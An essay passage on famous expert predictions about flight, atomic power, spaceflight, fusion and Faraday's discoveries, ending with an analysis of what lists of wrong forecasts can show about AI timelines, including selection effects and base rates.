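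Many Americans still refused to believe that the Wrights had flown. *They Wouldn't Believe*, by the brothers' biographer Fred Kelly, attributes much of this disbelief to scientists such as Newcomb. People who had read a famous astronomer's claim that flight was impossible saw no reason to believe reports that two bicycle mechanics had flown. The doubts largely ended in August 1908, when Wilbur flew before a crowd at Le Mans.

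### Atomic energy

Newcomb was more willing to believe in the power of atoms. In the same chapter on flying machines, he marvelled at radium and thought a few specks of it contained enough power to start a railway train. Thirty years later Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that nobody should expect to use such power.

According to the London *Times* account reproduced by Today in Science History, Rutherford said on 11 September 1933 that the energy from breaking down atoms was "a very poor kind of thing" and that anyone who expected a source of power from "these atoms" was "talking moonshine". He added that he hoped to get some idea in the next few years of what atoms were and how they worked, an admission that most people who repeat the remark leave out.

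Five days later, *Nature* published a more technical report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), which gives Rutherford's warning after reviewing experiments in which physicists fired fast particles at nuclei. By then newspapers had already altered the warning. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a cabled story in New Zealand's *Otago Daily Times*, quoted Rutherford as saying that experiments had "proved to be moonshine" the hopes of releasing atomic energy, which presented his judgement as a laboratory result. The story also described him as splitting the atom into "at least 80 constituents", which looks like a garbled reference to the eighty-odd known elements.

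A calculation shows why he was right about the method he described. His colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton were splitting lithium with protons, the nuclei of hydrogen atoms. A typical proton in the beam carried about half a million electronvolts (a tiny unit of energy used for single particles), and each successful hit released about 17 million. But only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. The experimenters therefore put in 100 million × 0.5 million = 50 trillion electronvolts for every 17 million they got back, or about three million times as much energy. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, compares this to making antimatter at CERN to fuel an engine.

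Better beams could not close a gap of that size, because a positively charged proton loses most of its energy to the electrons around the nuclei before it can hit one. A neutron has no charge, so electrons and nuclei exert no electric force on it. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory the year before, and the *Nature* report called it "a very powerful weapon of research". The lecture therefore included the tool that was needed, but nobody there seems to have connected it with producing power.

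Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, did so within weeks. He read about the speech in London and thought about it as he walked through the city. BBC's *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb* notes that he told the story twice with slightly different details but the same idea. If a neutron split a nucleus and released two more neutrons, each of these could split another nucleus, and the number would double with every round. If no neutrons escaped, the eightieth doubling would split about 10²⁴ nuclei, the number in roughly half a kilogram of uranium. Such a reaction needs no beam after it starts, so Rutherford's calculation does not apply.

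Szilard patented the idea in 1934 but had no material that would make it work. He tried several elements without success, and by December 1938 he was ready to abandon the patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. Until then, a careful observer could still have agreed with Rutherford. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford was less dismissive in private, and quietly advised a senior British defence official to keep an eye on the subject.

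Szilard recalled that when he began warning colleagues about uranium in early 1939, the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Asked to explain, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and put it at about ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent and treated the question as one that experiments could answer. By the spring of 1939, groups in Paris and New York had shown that splitting a uranium atom released more than one neutron on average. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago started a self-sustaining reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite. It produced about half a watt. The Soviet Union connected the first nuclear power station to a grid in 1954.

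Rutherford was right about firing charged particles at atoms, but the wider claim people took from his speech was proved wrong nine years later. His mistake is easier to understand than Newcomb's, because Newcomb overlooked gliders and engines that already worked, while the discovery that undermined Rutherford's view came more than five years after he spoke.

### Spaceflight

On 13 January 1920 the *New York Times* argued in an editorial that a rocket could not accelerate once it left the atmosphere, because it would have nothing to push against. The Smithsonian had just published a paper by Robert Goddard, an American physicist, that discussed sending a rocket to the Moon with enough flash powder for astronomers to see it land. The editorial writer said Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools".

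The writer had misunderstood Newton's third law. A rocket throws gas backwards, and the gas pushes the rocket forwards whether or not there is air behind it. A person on ice skates who throws a heavy ball forwards moves backwards for the same reason. Goddard had also fired small rockets in a vacuum chamber and found that they worked at least as well as in air. He described these experiments in the paper that the newspaper was ridiculing.

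The real obstacle was the amount of fuel a rocket needed. Without air resistance or gravity, the ratio of a rocket's starting weight to its final weight is e^(v/c), where v is the speed it gains and c is the speed of its exhaust. Goddard had reached exhaust speeds of about 2.4 kilometres a second. Escaping the Earth requires a speed of about 11.2 kilometres a second, so the ratio is e^(11.2/2.4), and the rocket must start out more than a hundred times as heavy as what escapes. With liquid hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust leaves at about 4.4 kilometres a second, the ratio falls to about 13. Dropping empty stages along the way reduces the starting weight further. A critic who had started from this formula would have concluded, correctly, that a Moon rocket was very expensive in 1920.

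German V-2 rockets climbed above the atmosphere in 1944. The newspaper printed its correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon, and said it regretted the error. The argument was already wrong when it appeared, and anyone with a physics textbook could have checked it.

In January 1956, Richard Woolley, Britain's newly appointed Astronomer Royal, told reporters that talk of space travel was "utter bilge". *Time* magazine's account shows that his objection was mainly to the cost. He did not think anyone would ever pay for it, and he said that the same amount spent on telescopes would teach people more about the universe.

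The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, 21 months later. If Woolley meant all spaceflight, neither bad timing nor a lack of information excuses his error, because the United States had publicly announced plans for a satellite in July 1955. If he meant journeys by people to the Moon, he was right that the cost would be enormous. Apollo cost about $25 billion, and at its peak NASA received more than 4% of the US federal budget. He failed to foresee that two rival governments would pay for prestige. His claim about telescopes may have been correct, but it was about what people should buy rather than what they would buy.

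### Fusion

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, as happens in the Sun. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, ventured to predict that people would find a controlled way to release this energy "within the next two decades". He expected this to solve the world's energy problems for ever, because the oceans contain a vast supply of fuel.

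Bhabha reasoned that people had already caused fusion with the hydrogen bomb, and he knew of no scientific law that ruled out a controlled version. He conceded that the technical problems were formidable, but reminded his audience that Fermi's pile was less than fifteen years old.

The comparison with Fermi's pile misled him. Neutrons will split uranium at room temperature, so once physicists knew about fission, they could get a reaction by stacking the right materials. Fusion is harder because nuclei repel each other, and on Earth they fuse at a useful rate only at around 100 million degrees. No solid container can hold a gas that hot, so physicists planned to confine it with magnetic fields, but the gas proved unstable and lost heat much faster than they had hoped.

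In January 1958 British physicists announced that their machine ZETA had probably achieved fusion. Cockcroft, who by then led British atomic research, told the press he was 90% certain. Within about four months the team found that the neutrons they had detected came from another process. Later that year an American machine called Scylla did produce a little genuine fusion. Bhabha was plainly talking about a source of energy, so his forecast failed in 1975, though on a literal reading his "method" arrived early with Scylla.

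A 1976 US government plan for fusion set new dates for a demonstration power plant, ranging from about 1990 to 2005 depending on the budget. The planners also identified a level of spending at which they expected never to build one, and actual spending later fell below that level. In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant by the turn of the century, but then did not provide the money.

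Fusion researchers can fairly cite this history, because a forecast that depends on a budget is not refuted when nobody provides the budget. But Bhabha did not make his prediction conditional on funding, and money would not have removed every difficulty. The National Ignition Facility in California, which cost about $3.5 billion, aimed to get more energy from a fuel capsule than its lasers delivered. Its target date was 2012, but it did not succeed until 5 December 2022, when the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and fusion released 3.15.

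That result settled an old scientific question but did not produce a power source. The facility drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to fire the lasers, so the fusion released about 1% of the energy used. In 2025 the output reached 8.6 megajoules, still under 3% of the energy drawn. ITER, an international magnetic fusion machine under construction in France, was once due to start in 2016. Its managers announced in 2024 that research would start in 2034 and full fusion experiments would follow in 2039. Private companies promise to be much quicker. Helion, an American firm, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028.

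Bhabha was right that no known law forbids fusion power, and the fuel is as plentiful as he said. But he inferred from the first point that engineers would achieve it in twenty years, and 71 years later they had not.

### Claims that doubters rightly rejected

Doubters have also been right about reported discoveries. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected French physicist, reported a new kind of radiation that he called N-rays. His evidence was that a faint spark or a glowing screen looked slightly brighter when the rays reached it. Over the next year or so more than a hundred scientists, most of them French, published on the rays, but several leading laboratories abroad could not detect them.

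The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in September 1904. Blondlot was using an aluminium prism to spread the rays into a spectrum and reading their positions in a dark room. Wood quietly removed the prism, and the readings continued as before. He described this in *Nature* about a week later, some eighteen months after the rays were first announced, and interest outside France soon collapsed.

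The claim of cold fusion lasted an even shorter time. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced fusion in a jar at room temperature, by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. They reported more heat than chemistry could explain. Ordinary fusion of heavy hydrogen would have released roughly a trillion neutrons a second for each watt of heat, enough to endanger anyone standing beside the jar, but the measured radiation was far weaker than that.

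Laboratories around the world immediately tried the experiment, and most failed to produce the reported heat. By early May, critics at a meeting of the American Physical Society had shown serious errors in the Utah measurements. A US government panel concluded in November that the evidence for a new nuclear process was not persuasive. A few researchers continued, and a team funded by Google searched for the effect for several years before reporting in 2019 that it had found no sign of it.

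Critics could settle both cases quickly because the claims were about the present. If N-rays existed, other physicists should have been able to see them right away. Nobody in 1955 could test Bhabha's forecast of a fusion plant in 1975 that way. The Wrights' claim to have flown was also about the present, but it took longer to settle because the brothers made few public flights before 1908 while they tried to protect their invention.

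### Examples in nature, physical limits and trends

Three kinds of evidence might have helped a forecaster before the outcome was known: a working example, a physical limit and a measured trend.

| Project | Working example | Physical limit | Measured trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, 1901–1903 | Birds, gliders and Langley's models | Weight grows faster than wing area, unless speed or design changes | Longer glides and lighter engines |
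| Atomic power, 1933 | Radioactive elements release energy, but slowly | Particle beams lose far more energy than they yield | None that pointed to a chain reaction |
| Spaceflight, 1920 | Small rockets in a vacuum chamber | The fuel needed grows exponentially with speed | Hardly any before the 1930s |
| Fusion power, 1955 | The Sun and the hydrogen bomb | None that forbids it, but the gas must be extremely hot | None yet |

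A working example shows that something is possible, but not when people will manage to build it. People had watched birds for thousands of years before they flew, and Bhabha's timetable for fusion power proved wrong even though the Sun shows that fusion is possible. Human brains are the equivalent example for machine intelligence. The example also has to resemble what engineers are trying to build. Newcomb was right that a bird does not prove that a man can fly, but he gave too little weight to Langley's models and Lilienthal's glides, which were much closer to an aeroplane. The Sun is a poor model for a power station because it holds its fuel together with its own gravity.

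The physical limits in the table were all real, but the doubters went wrong when they treated a limit on one method as a limit on every method. Rutherford's calculation applied only to beams of charged particles, and Newcomb's only to machines of one design at one speed. The critics of cold fusion had a stronger case because they checked a specific claim against the radiation that the claimed process should have produced.

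Progress in fusion later became measurable. Physicists combine the density of the hot gas, its temperature and the time it holds its heat into one number, and between about 1970 and the late 1990s the best value roughly doubled every two years. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected a working reactor soon after 2000. In 1997 a European machine, JET, released 16 megawatts of fusion power while using 24 megawatts to heat the gas. Progress then slowed sharply, because the next step required a much larger machine that governments took decades to agree on and build. Computer makers could pay for each improvement by selling the previous one, but a fusion reactor that falls slightly short of producing net power earns almost nothing.

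## Was Faraday's work on electromagnetism dismissed?

Collections of mistaken dismissals of flight and atomic power sometimes include the work of the English scientist Michael Faraday, whose discoveries led to electric motors and generators. In the usual story, an important visitor sees his work and cannot think of a use for it. Some versions date the work to 1813, when Faraday was a 21-year-old bookbinder who had not yet discovered anything. That March, the Royal Institution in London hired him as a laboratory assistant on the recommendation of the chemist Humphry Davy. Tyndall's *Faraday as a Discoverer* reprints the minute of the meeting where he was hired, which is about a vacant job and does not mention electricity.

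In 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted announced that an electric current in a wire deflects a nearby compass needle. Until then most scientists had thought electricity and magnetism were separate. Faraday used the connection to produce continuous motion in September 1821 and produced a current from magnetism in August 1831.

### The two experiments

For the 1821 experiment, Faraday stood a magnet upright in a bowl of mercury and hung a wire from a hook so that its lower end dipped into the liquid. Mercury conducts electricity, so the end of the wire could move without breaking the circuit. When he passed a current through the wire and the mercury, the wire circled the magnet for as long as the current flowed. The magnet pushed the wire sideways rather than inwards or outwards, and electric motors work on the same principle.

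Since a current could produce magnetism, many scientists, including Faraday, then tried to use a magnet to produce a current. They failed for ten years, largely because they expected a steady magnet to give a steady current.

On 29 August 1831 Faraday tested an iron ring with two separate coils of wire on opposite sides. He connected one coil to a battery and the other to a galvanometer, an instrument whose needle moves when a current passes. The needle jumped when he connected the battery, settled back while the current flowed, and jumped the other way when he disconnected the battery. A current appeared in the second coil only while the magnetism was changing. Al-Khalili (2015) recounts in *The birth of the electric machines* that the needle spun round four or five times with a stronger battery.

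This effect is electromagnetic induction. Within weeks, Faraday also produced it by pushing a bar magnet in and out of a coil, and then by spinning a copper disc between the poles of a large magnet. The disc gave a continuous current, which made it the first electric generator.

The French physicist André-Marie Ampère had probably seen induction in 1822. According to *Faraday, Michael* (James, 2004), his own theory prevented him from realising what he had seen. He was an expert who failed to understand his own result, but he did not reject Faraday's.

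### A quarrel over credit

Faraday published the rotating wire in October 1821 and went on holiday. He came home to find people in scientific London whispering about him. In *Faraday to James Stodart 8 October 1821*, a letter to a friend with whom he had studied steel alloys, he listed the four charges as he understood them:

- He had not acknowledged what he learned while assisting Davy with experiments on the subject.
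- He had concealed the theory of William Hyde Wollaston, an eminent chemist.
- He had taken up the subject while Wollaston was still working on it.
- He had used Wollaston's ideas to get his result, without saying so.

All four concern honesty and credit, not whether the wire went round. People who thought the result was false would have had little reason to argue about who deserved credit for it.

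Faraday answered that he had avoided naming Wollaston because Wollaston had published nothing. He had not seen the apparatus, and as far as he knew Wollaston had dropped the subject about seven months earlier. He had found the rotation while repeating other people's experiments for a review article. He also regretted publishing in a rush.

Wollaston had expected a wire carrying a current to spin on its own axis, whereas Faraday's wire travelled round the magnet. Faraday tried to produce the spin Wollaston expected, but failed. Tyndall, a physicist who later worked with Faraday, at first described the two ideas as much the same, but corrected this in the preface to the second edition of his book. Faraday's critics had a better case about Davy, because Faraday himself said he had assisted in nearly all of Davy's experiments on the subject and that they had prepared his mind for his own work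 on it.

On 30 October 1821 Faraday appealed directly to Wollaston in a letter, asking for a few minutes' conversation and offering him a miniature of the apparatus, small enough to fit in a tube (*Faraday to William Hyde Wollaston 30 October 1821*). According to James (2021) in *Frank James on Davy, Faraday, and electro-magnetic rotations*, Wollaston replied loftily that he had no strong feelings on the matter, and the rumours died down. Dunn writes in *A small revolution* that by November Faraday was sending portable versions to other investigators, which let them see the rotation for themselves.

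Davy revived the quarrel in March 1823. Speaking as president of the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific body, he said Wollaston would have discovered the rotation if not for an accident to his apparatus. He then opposed Faraday's election as a fellow, but the society elected Faraday early in 1824. Faraday also argued with Ampère in 1822 and 1823 about why the wire rotated, though both men accepted that it did.

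### Praise after 1831

Scientists took up induction so quickly that Faraday worried about losing the credit. He described it to the Royal Society on 24 November 1831, but the society had just started sending papers to referees, and his did not appear in print until about April 1832. In January he wrote to its secretary that French scientists might hear of his results, repeat them and publish first. Two Italians read a letter he had sent to Paris and published their own experiments before his full paper was out. In America, Joseph Henry had independently discovered a form of induction but published later.

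In 1832 the Royal Society gave Faraday the Copley Medal, its highest award, and Oxford gave him an honorary degree. John Henry Newman and other churchmen condemned the degree, but on religious grounds. Faraday, who belonged to a small Protestant sect, and the three other scientists honoured with him were all outside the Church of England. In 1833 a wealthy supporter of the Royal Institution endowed a professorship of chemistry there on condition that Faraday be the first to hold it.

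The nearest thing to a dismissal in these years comes from a story a friend told Tyndall. At Oxford in 1832, Faraday drew a spark from a magnet before a large audience. A dean came in, listened to an explanation, and said he was sorry for it, because it was "putting new arms into the hands of the incendiary". An Oxford newspaper misreported "incendiary" as "infidel". The dean did not doubt that the spark was real. Farm labourers had recently been burning hayricks, and he worried that they would use it to start more fires.

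Faraday did write in 1857 that his magnetic spark had met with distaste "even in high places", and he compared this reaction to the annoyance of chemists who had just perfected their theories when Davy discovered potassium. But people can dislike a result without disbelieving it, and the honours he received in 1832 and 1833 show that the distaste did him little harm.

### The idea that did meet resistance

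Faraday's explanation of his experiments met much more resistance. If you scatter iron filings on paper over a magnet, they form curves from one pole to the other. Faraday called these curves lines of force. He came to think they showed something physically present in the space around the magnet, which carried the magnet's influence from place to place.

Most mathematicians instead supposed that magnetic poles act on each other directly across empty space, an idea called action at a distance. As with Newton's gravity, the force falls as the square of the distance, so at twice the distance it is a quarter as strong. To find the total force on a compass needle, they added up the forces from all the poles nearby. The method was exact and gave the right answers. Faraday knew little mathematics, and to people trained in it his lines of force looked like a sketch rather than a theory.

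George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, put this objection strongly in February 1855, after Faraday had lectured on the subject. He wrote to John Barlow, the Royal Institution's secretary, that calculations from the inverse-square law matched the facts precisely, and that he could vouch for this because his staff made such calculations all the time. He could hardly imagine anyone who knew of this agreement hesitating between the law and "anything so vague and varying as lines of force".

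Airy did not think poorly of Faraday as an experimenter. In *George Biddell Airy to Faraday 7 February 1855*, written the same day, he asked Faraday for help with a telegraph line to Deal whose instruments were moving before anyone had connected the battery. He mentioned at the end that Barlow might show Faraday some criticism. Later that year France awarded Faraday a Grand Medal of Honour and made him a Commander of the Legion of Honour.

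Faraday replied, through Barlow, that he had never denied the inverse-square law and that both pictures led to the same mathematical results. For example, if lines spread out evenly from a single pole, then at twice the distance they pass through a sphere with four times the area, so each square inch gets a quarter as many lines. If the force is proportional to the number of lines per square inch, it also falls to a quarter. Airy's calculations were therefore not evidence against the lines, nor a reason for him to adopt them.

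William Whewell, the master of Trinity College, Cambridge, disagreed with Airy. In *William Whewell to Faraday 12 February 1855*, he told Faraday that the older theory could explain ordinary magnets perfectly well, but that he could not make sense of it when it was applied to electric currents or diamagnetism, the weak repulsion that magnets exert on substances such as bismuth. He thought lines of force were the only way to set out the facts in those cases. He also warned that ordinary readers could not follow Faraday's account and asked for more diagrams.

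If the space around a magnet carries its influence, the influence might take time to travel, while in the simplest form of action at a distance it arrives at once. Faraday saw this and spent part of 1857 trying to measure the delay. He estimated that his apparatus could detect a speed of up to about 2,600 miles a second, roughly a seventieth of the speed of light. He noted that if magnetism travelled nearly as fast as light, as it does, the search looked hopeless.

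Three younger physicists changed the verdict. In the 1840s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, showed that the equations for electrical attraction have the same form as those for heat flowing through a solid. Heat passes from one bit of matter to the next, so such mathematics fitted Faraday's picture as well as Airy's. James Clerk Maxwell credited Thomson with first convincing him that neither Faraday nor the mathematicians were wrong, according to an 1882 biography of Maxwell excerpted in In Compliance's *Faraday's Lines of Force and Maxwell's Theory of the Electromagnetic Field*.

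Maxwell began to describe Faraday's lines of force mathematically in a paper he read in 1855 and 1856, treating them as if they marked the flow of a fluid. In *Faraday to James Clerk Maxwell 25 March 1857*, Faraday wrote that he had been "almost frightened" to see such mathematical force applied to the subject, and then surprised that "the subject stood it so well".

By 1862 Maxwell had a result that Airy's method could not give. His theory implied that electric and magnetic disturbances travel as waves, at a speed he could calculate from electrical measurements. He got about 193,000 miles a second. A well-known measurement of the speed of light was about 196,000, so he concluded that light was probably a wave of this kind. Many physicists, including Thomson, remained unconvinced.

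Heinrich Hertz produced such waves in his laboratory in Germany in 1887 and 1888. Sparks in one circuit set off tiny sparks in an unconnected loop of wire across the room. He measured the length of the waves by reflecting them off a metal sheet, and found that they travelled at a finite speed close to that of light. After that, few physicists defended instantaneous action at a distance in electricity and magnetism.

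This was about forty years after Faraday first worked out his theory of fields, and more than twenty after he died. Airy's preference was reasonable in 1855, because nobody could yet name a measurement that would come out differently under the two views. But he was wrong to think that no well-informed person could hesitate between the two. Five days after Airy's letter, Whewell wrote to Faraday about facts that the older theory handled badly.

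### "What use is it?"

In *Authenticity of Scientific Anecdotes*, the historian I. B. Cohen (1946) complained of two stories about Faraday that appeared in books and articles every year. In both, a dignitary, usually the prime minister, watches Faraday demonstrate induced currents and asks what good they are. In one, Faraday replies, "What good is a new-born baby?" In the other, he says, "Soon you will be able to tax it."

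The tax story goes back to the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who told it in the 1899 edition of *Democracy and Liberty*, 32 years after Faraday's death. Today in Science History's *Michael Faraday* quotes the passage. Lecky heard the story secondhand, from an unnamed friend of Faraday's. In it, the politician William Gladstone asks what use a new discovery is, and Faraday answers that there is "every probability that you will soon be able to tax it".

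Snopes' *Michael Faraday 'Tax' Quote* (2000) rates the story false, partly because Gladstone first became prime minister in 1868, the year after Faraday died. That disproves the popular version but not Lecky's, which doesn't call Gladstone prime minister. Gladstone presented his first budget as Chancellor of the Exchequer in 1853, when a joke to him about taxes would have made sense. But induction was then more than twenty years old, so it can hardly have been the "new discovery", which Lecky didn't identify. Faraday may have made the remark, but nobody has found a record of it from his lifetime.

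The remark about the baby comes from Benjamin Franklin, who is supposed to have made it about the first balloon flights in Paris in 1783. Faraday repeated it, with credit to Franklin, in an early lecture to the City Philosophical Society, a club of young Londoners who taught each other science. Speaking of people who ask of every new fact, "What is its use?", he quoted Franklin's answer, "What is the use of an infant?", and added another for experimenters, "Endeavour to make it useful."

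The lecture was about chlorine, which had seemed useless when Carl Scheele discovered it in the 1770s and had since become valuable for bleaching cloth. Faraday gave the lecture in 1816, though Tyndall dates it to 1817. IET's *Chemistry Lectures*, a catalogue entry for his manuscript notes, lists chlorine in the fifth lecture of a series that ran from 1816 to 1819. So he quoted Franklin at least twelve years before he discovered induction. He could have repeated the line to a visitor in the 1830s, but the lecture is enough to explain why the line is attributed to him.

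Even if both stories were true, they would describe a politician asking a fair question. Neither includes a scientist who said the discovery was false or would never matter.

### How long the uses took

In 1831, Faraday made his own prediction, which is better documented than either reply. He wrote that he had preferred to look for new facts rather than make the known effects stronger, "being assured that the latter would find their full development hereafter", but he did not say when.

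| Year | Use of induction | Years after 1831 |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Hippolyte Pixii builds a hand-cranked generator in Paris | 1 |
| 1844 | A Birmingham workshop builds a generator for electroplating metal | 13 |
| 1858 | A generator powers a trial light at the South Foreland lighthouse | 27 |
| 1871 | Zénobe Gramme demonstrates a dynamo that sells widely to industry | 40 |
| 1882 | Public power stations open in London and New York | 51 |

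The early generators were weak for their size because they relied on permanent steel magnets. In 1866 and 1867 several inventors found that a generator could feed part of its own current to electromagnets, which are much stronger. Customers also had little reason to buy much electricity until there were good lamps. Batteries were adequate for many telegraphs, including Airy's line to Deal.

In 1868, the only practical benefits Tyndall could list were medical treatment, telegraphs and a few brilliant lighthouses. Thompson's *Michael Faraday, His Life and Work* (1898) describes the great growth of electrical engineering in "the last twenty years", or since about 1878. Electric motors also didn't succeed commercially until late in the century, more than fifty years after Faraday first made a wire circle a magnet.

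Experts accepted Faraday's discovery of induction at once, and there is no good evidence that any leading scientist said it would never matter. That prediction would have been badly wrong, but someone who said in 1831 that induction would not support a large industry for thirty years would have been right. The case is therefore a poor example of experts dismissing a discovery, but it does show how long an important one can take to become useful, even after experts accept it.

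## What can a list of famous wrong predictions prove?

Collections of foolish predictions often put the stories about Faraday next to Newcomb's and Rutherford's remarks. People use these collections to support two conclusions. The weaker one is that an expert's doubt does not prove that something is impossible or far off. The stronger one is that doubt is a sign the thing is near, so we should expect machine intelligence sooner because experts scoff at it.

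The Wright brothers' example is enough to establish the modest conclusion that confident experts can be wrong. The strong conclusion depends on how often doubters turn out to be right, which we can't learn from a list of their mistakes.

### Failures of nerve and imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made the best-known argument from such cases in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. He described two kinds of mistake. One is a failure of nerve, in which the critic has all the relevant facts but still can't see where they lead. *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reprints online the chapter where he discusses it.

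One of his examples is A. W. Bickerton, a professor who argued in 1926 that nobody could shoot anything to the Moon. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases fewer than 1,500. He concluded that the explosive could not even lift itself and that the idea was "basically impossible". But the fuel doesn't have to escape. It can burn close to the Earth and pass its energy to the payload, so Bickerton's figures only showed that each pound of payload needs at least ten pounds of explosive.

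In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at about one ton. He found no fault with Campbell's mathematics, but Campbell had assumed a wasteful route and such slow acceleration that the rocket would burn most of its fuel overcoming gravity at low altitude.

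Critics had heard the argument from past mistakes by 1936, when Richard Woolley reviewed a book on rockets for *Nature*. Its author had asked readers to remember that people once thought flight impossible. Woolley, who would call space travel "utter bilge" twenty years later, replied that such an analogy "may be misleading". He was wrong about rockets, but his point about the argument was fair.

Clarke's second kind of mistake, the failure of imagination, happens when a critic reasons correctly from the known facts but the vital ones are still undiscovered. In *Arthur C. Clarke: use your imagination to see the future* (2017), a reprint of the next chapter, his main example is the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never know what the stars are made of. Within about 25 years, physicists were identifying chemical elements in the Sun from the colours missing in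 its light. Clarke did not blame Comte, because nobody in 1835 could have imagined the instrument that made this possible. He also classed Rutherford's mistake as a failure of imagination.

This is the best part of Clarke's argument, because it shows that even a careful expert can be wrong about what is impossible. But an undiscovered fact could in principle rescue any project, including a hopeless one. The inventor of a perpetual-motion machine can appeal to unknown physics just as Szilard could have in 1933.

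Clarke claimed more than his cases support. He wrote that anything theoretically possible "will be achieved in practice", whatever the technical difficulties, if people want it enough. No event could refute this, because it includes no date and anyone can blame a failure on a lack of desire. Bhabha could have quoted it in support of fusion power in 1955, but it would not have helped him predict whether fusion power would arrive by 1975.

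One of Clarke's cases is also weaker than he suggested. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, told a Senate committee that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a chosen city was "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union first flew a missile over that distance in August 1957. Whether Bush was wrong depends on whether twelve years counts as "many". His advice was worse than his forecast. He told the senators to leave such rockets out of their thinking, and according to Clarke the Pentagon virtually abandoned them for almost five years.

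### Why "fifty years" can sound right until the end

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the history of wrong predictions to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that important inventions often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to the people who go on to build them. His examples include Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away and Fermi's doubts about a chain reaction.

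Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect this:

- Progress depends on whoever knows the most, while most experts know only what is common knowledge in their field. They can't tell how close the leading project is.
- Experts judge a goal by how hard it would be with their present tools. When Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how old a neural-network result has to be before one graduate student can reproduce it in a week, the commonest answer was five years.
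- "I don't see how to do it" feels the same from the inside whether the answer is two years away or fifty.

He explicitly rejected the conclusion that the words "fifty years" are a sign that something is about to happen, since people also said them when flight really was fifty years away. He thought the words carry very little information about timing, and that anyone who waits for experts to agree that AGI is close will wait too long.

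Yudkowsky also described a conference panel at which well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One was about Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The best programs then got 50–60% right, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80–90% in that time.

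A few months later a program reached about 70%, and Yudkowsky guessed that the panellist was getting nervous. The prediction seems to have only just held, since published scores did not pass 80% until mid-2019. The panellists' hesitation is still good evidence that they had not based "very far off" on a detailed picture of the next few years.

One reader answered Yudkowsky's historical argument with the example of a twenty-sided die. If you roll it until you get a 1, you should expect to need 20 more rolls on average, even just before the roll that succeeds.

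The same reasoning applies to inventions. Suppose a technology has a 2% chance of arriving in any year, however long people have already waited. The average wait is then always 50 years, and a perfectly informed forecaster would say so every year. The chance of arrival within two years is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. But a historian who studies only technologies that did arrive will find that the forecaster gave an average wait of 50 years shortly before each one arrived.

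The pattern Yudkowsky found could therefore appear even if nobody had made a mistake. This doesn't excuse experts who sound certain. If the chance of arrival is 2% each year, someone who rules it out for the next ten years will be wrong about 18% of the time. Fermi, by contrast, gave a chain reaction a 10% chance, and the fact that one was achieved does little to discredit his forecast.

### The dismissals that nobody remembers

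The astronomer Carl Sagan made the best-known objection to these lists in *Broca's Brain* (1979). He wrote that people laughed at Columbus, the steamboat builder Robert Fulton and the Wright brothers, "But they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." His point was that being laughed at doesn't show that someone is right.

Columbus is an odd example for such a list, because his critics were right. They thought Asia was too far west of Spain for a ship to reach, and Columbus had estimated the distance to Japan at less than a quarter of the true figure. He survived because he reached a continent that neither side knew about.

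Correct dismissals rarely become famous. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris decided to stop examining designs for perpetual-motion machines and proofs that claimed to square the circle. The decision was a good one, but nobody puts it in a book of expert judgements because nothing surprising followed, and hardly anyone remembers the inventors either. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the examples we see were picked for how they turned out. To correct for it, we need the base rate, which is how often something happens across all comparable cases, including the forgotten ones.

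Suppose that inventors propose 1,000 ambitious, controversial projects, of which 100 eventually succeed. Suppose also that experts dismiss 50 of the 100 successes and 810 of the 900 failures.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts dismissed it | 50 | 810 | 860 | 5.8% |
| Experts did not dismiss it | 50 | 90 | 140 | 36% |
| All projects | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

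These experts are useful, because a project they haven't dismissed is about six times as likely to succeed as one they have. But they also dismissed half of the projects that succeeded, which makes 50 mistakes. A reader who saw only those 50 would conclude that expert dismissal is worthless, or even a sign that a project will succeed.

Much worse experts could have made the same 50 mistakes. The next table keeps those 50 mistakes and changes only the number of failed projects that the experts dismissed.

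| Failures that experts dismissed | Success rate if dismissed | Success rate if not dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 810 of 900 | 5.8% | 36% |
| 450 of 900 | 10% | 10% |
| 360 of 900 | 12% | 8.5% |

In the second row, the experts do no better than a coin toss. In the third, the strong conclusion is true, and dismissal is a mildly good sign. A book of famous mistakes would be identical in all three cases, because which row applies depends entirely on failures that the book leaves out.

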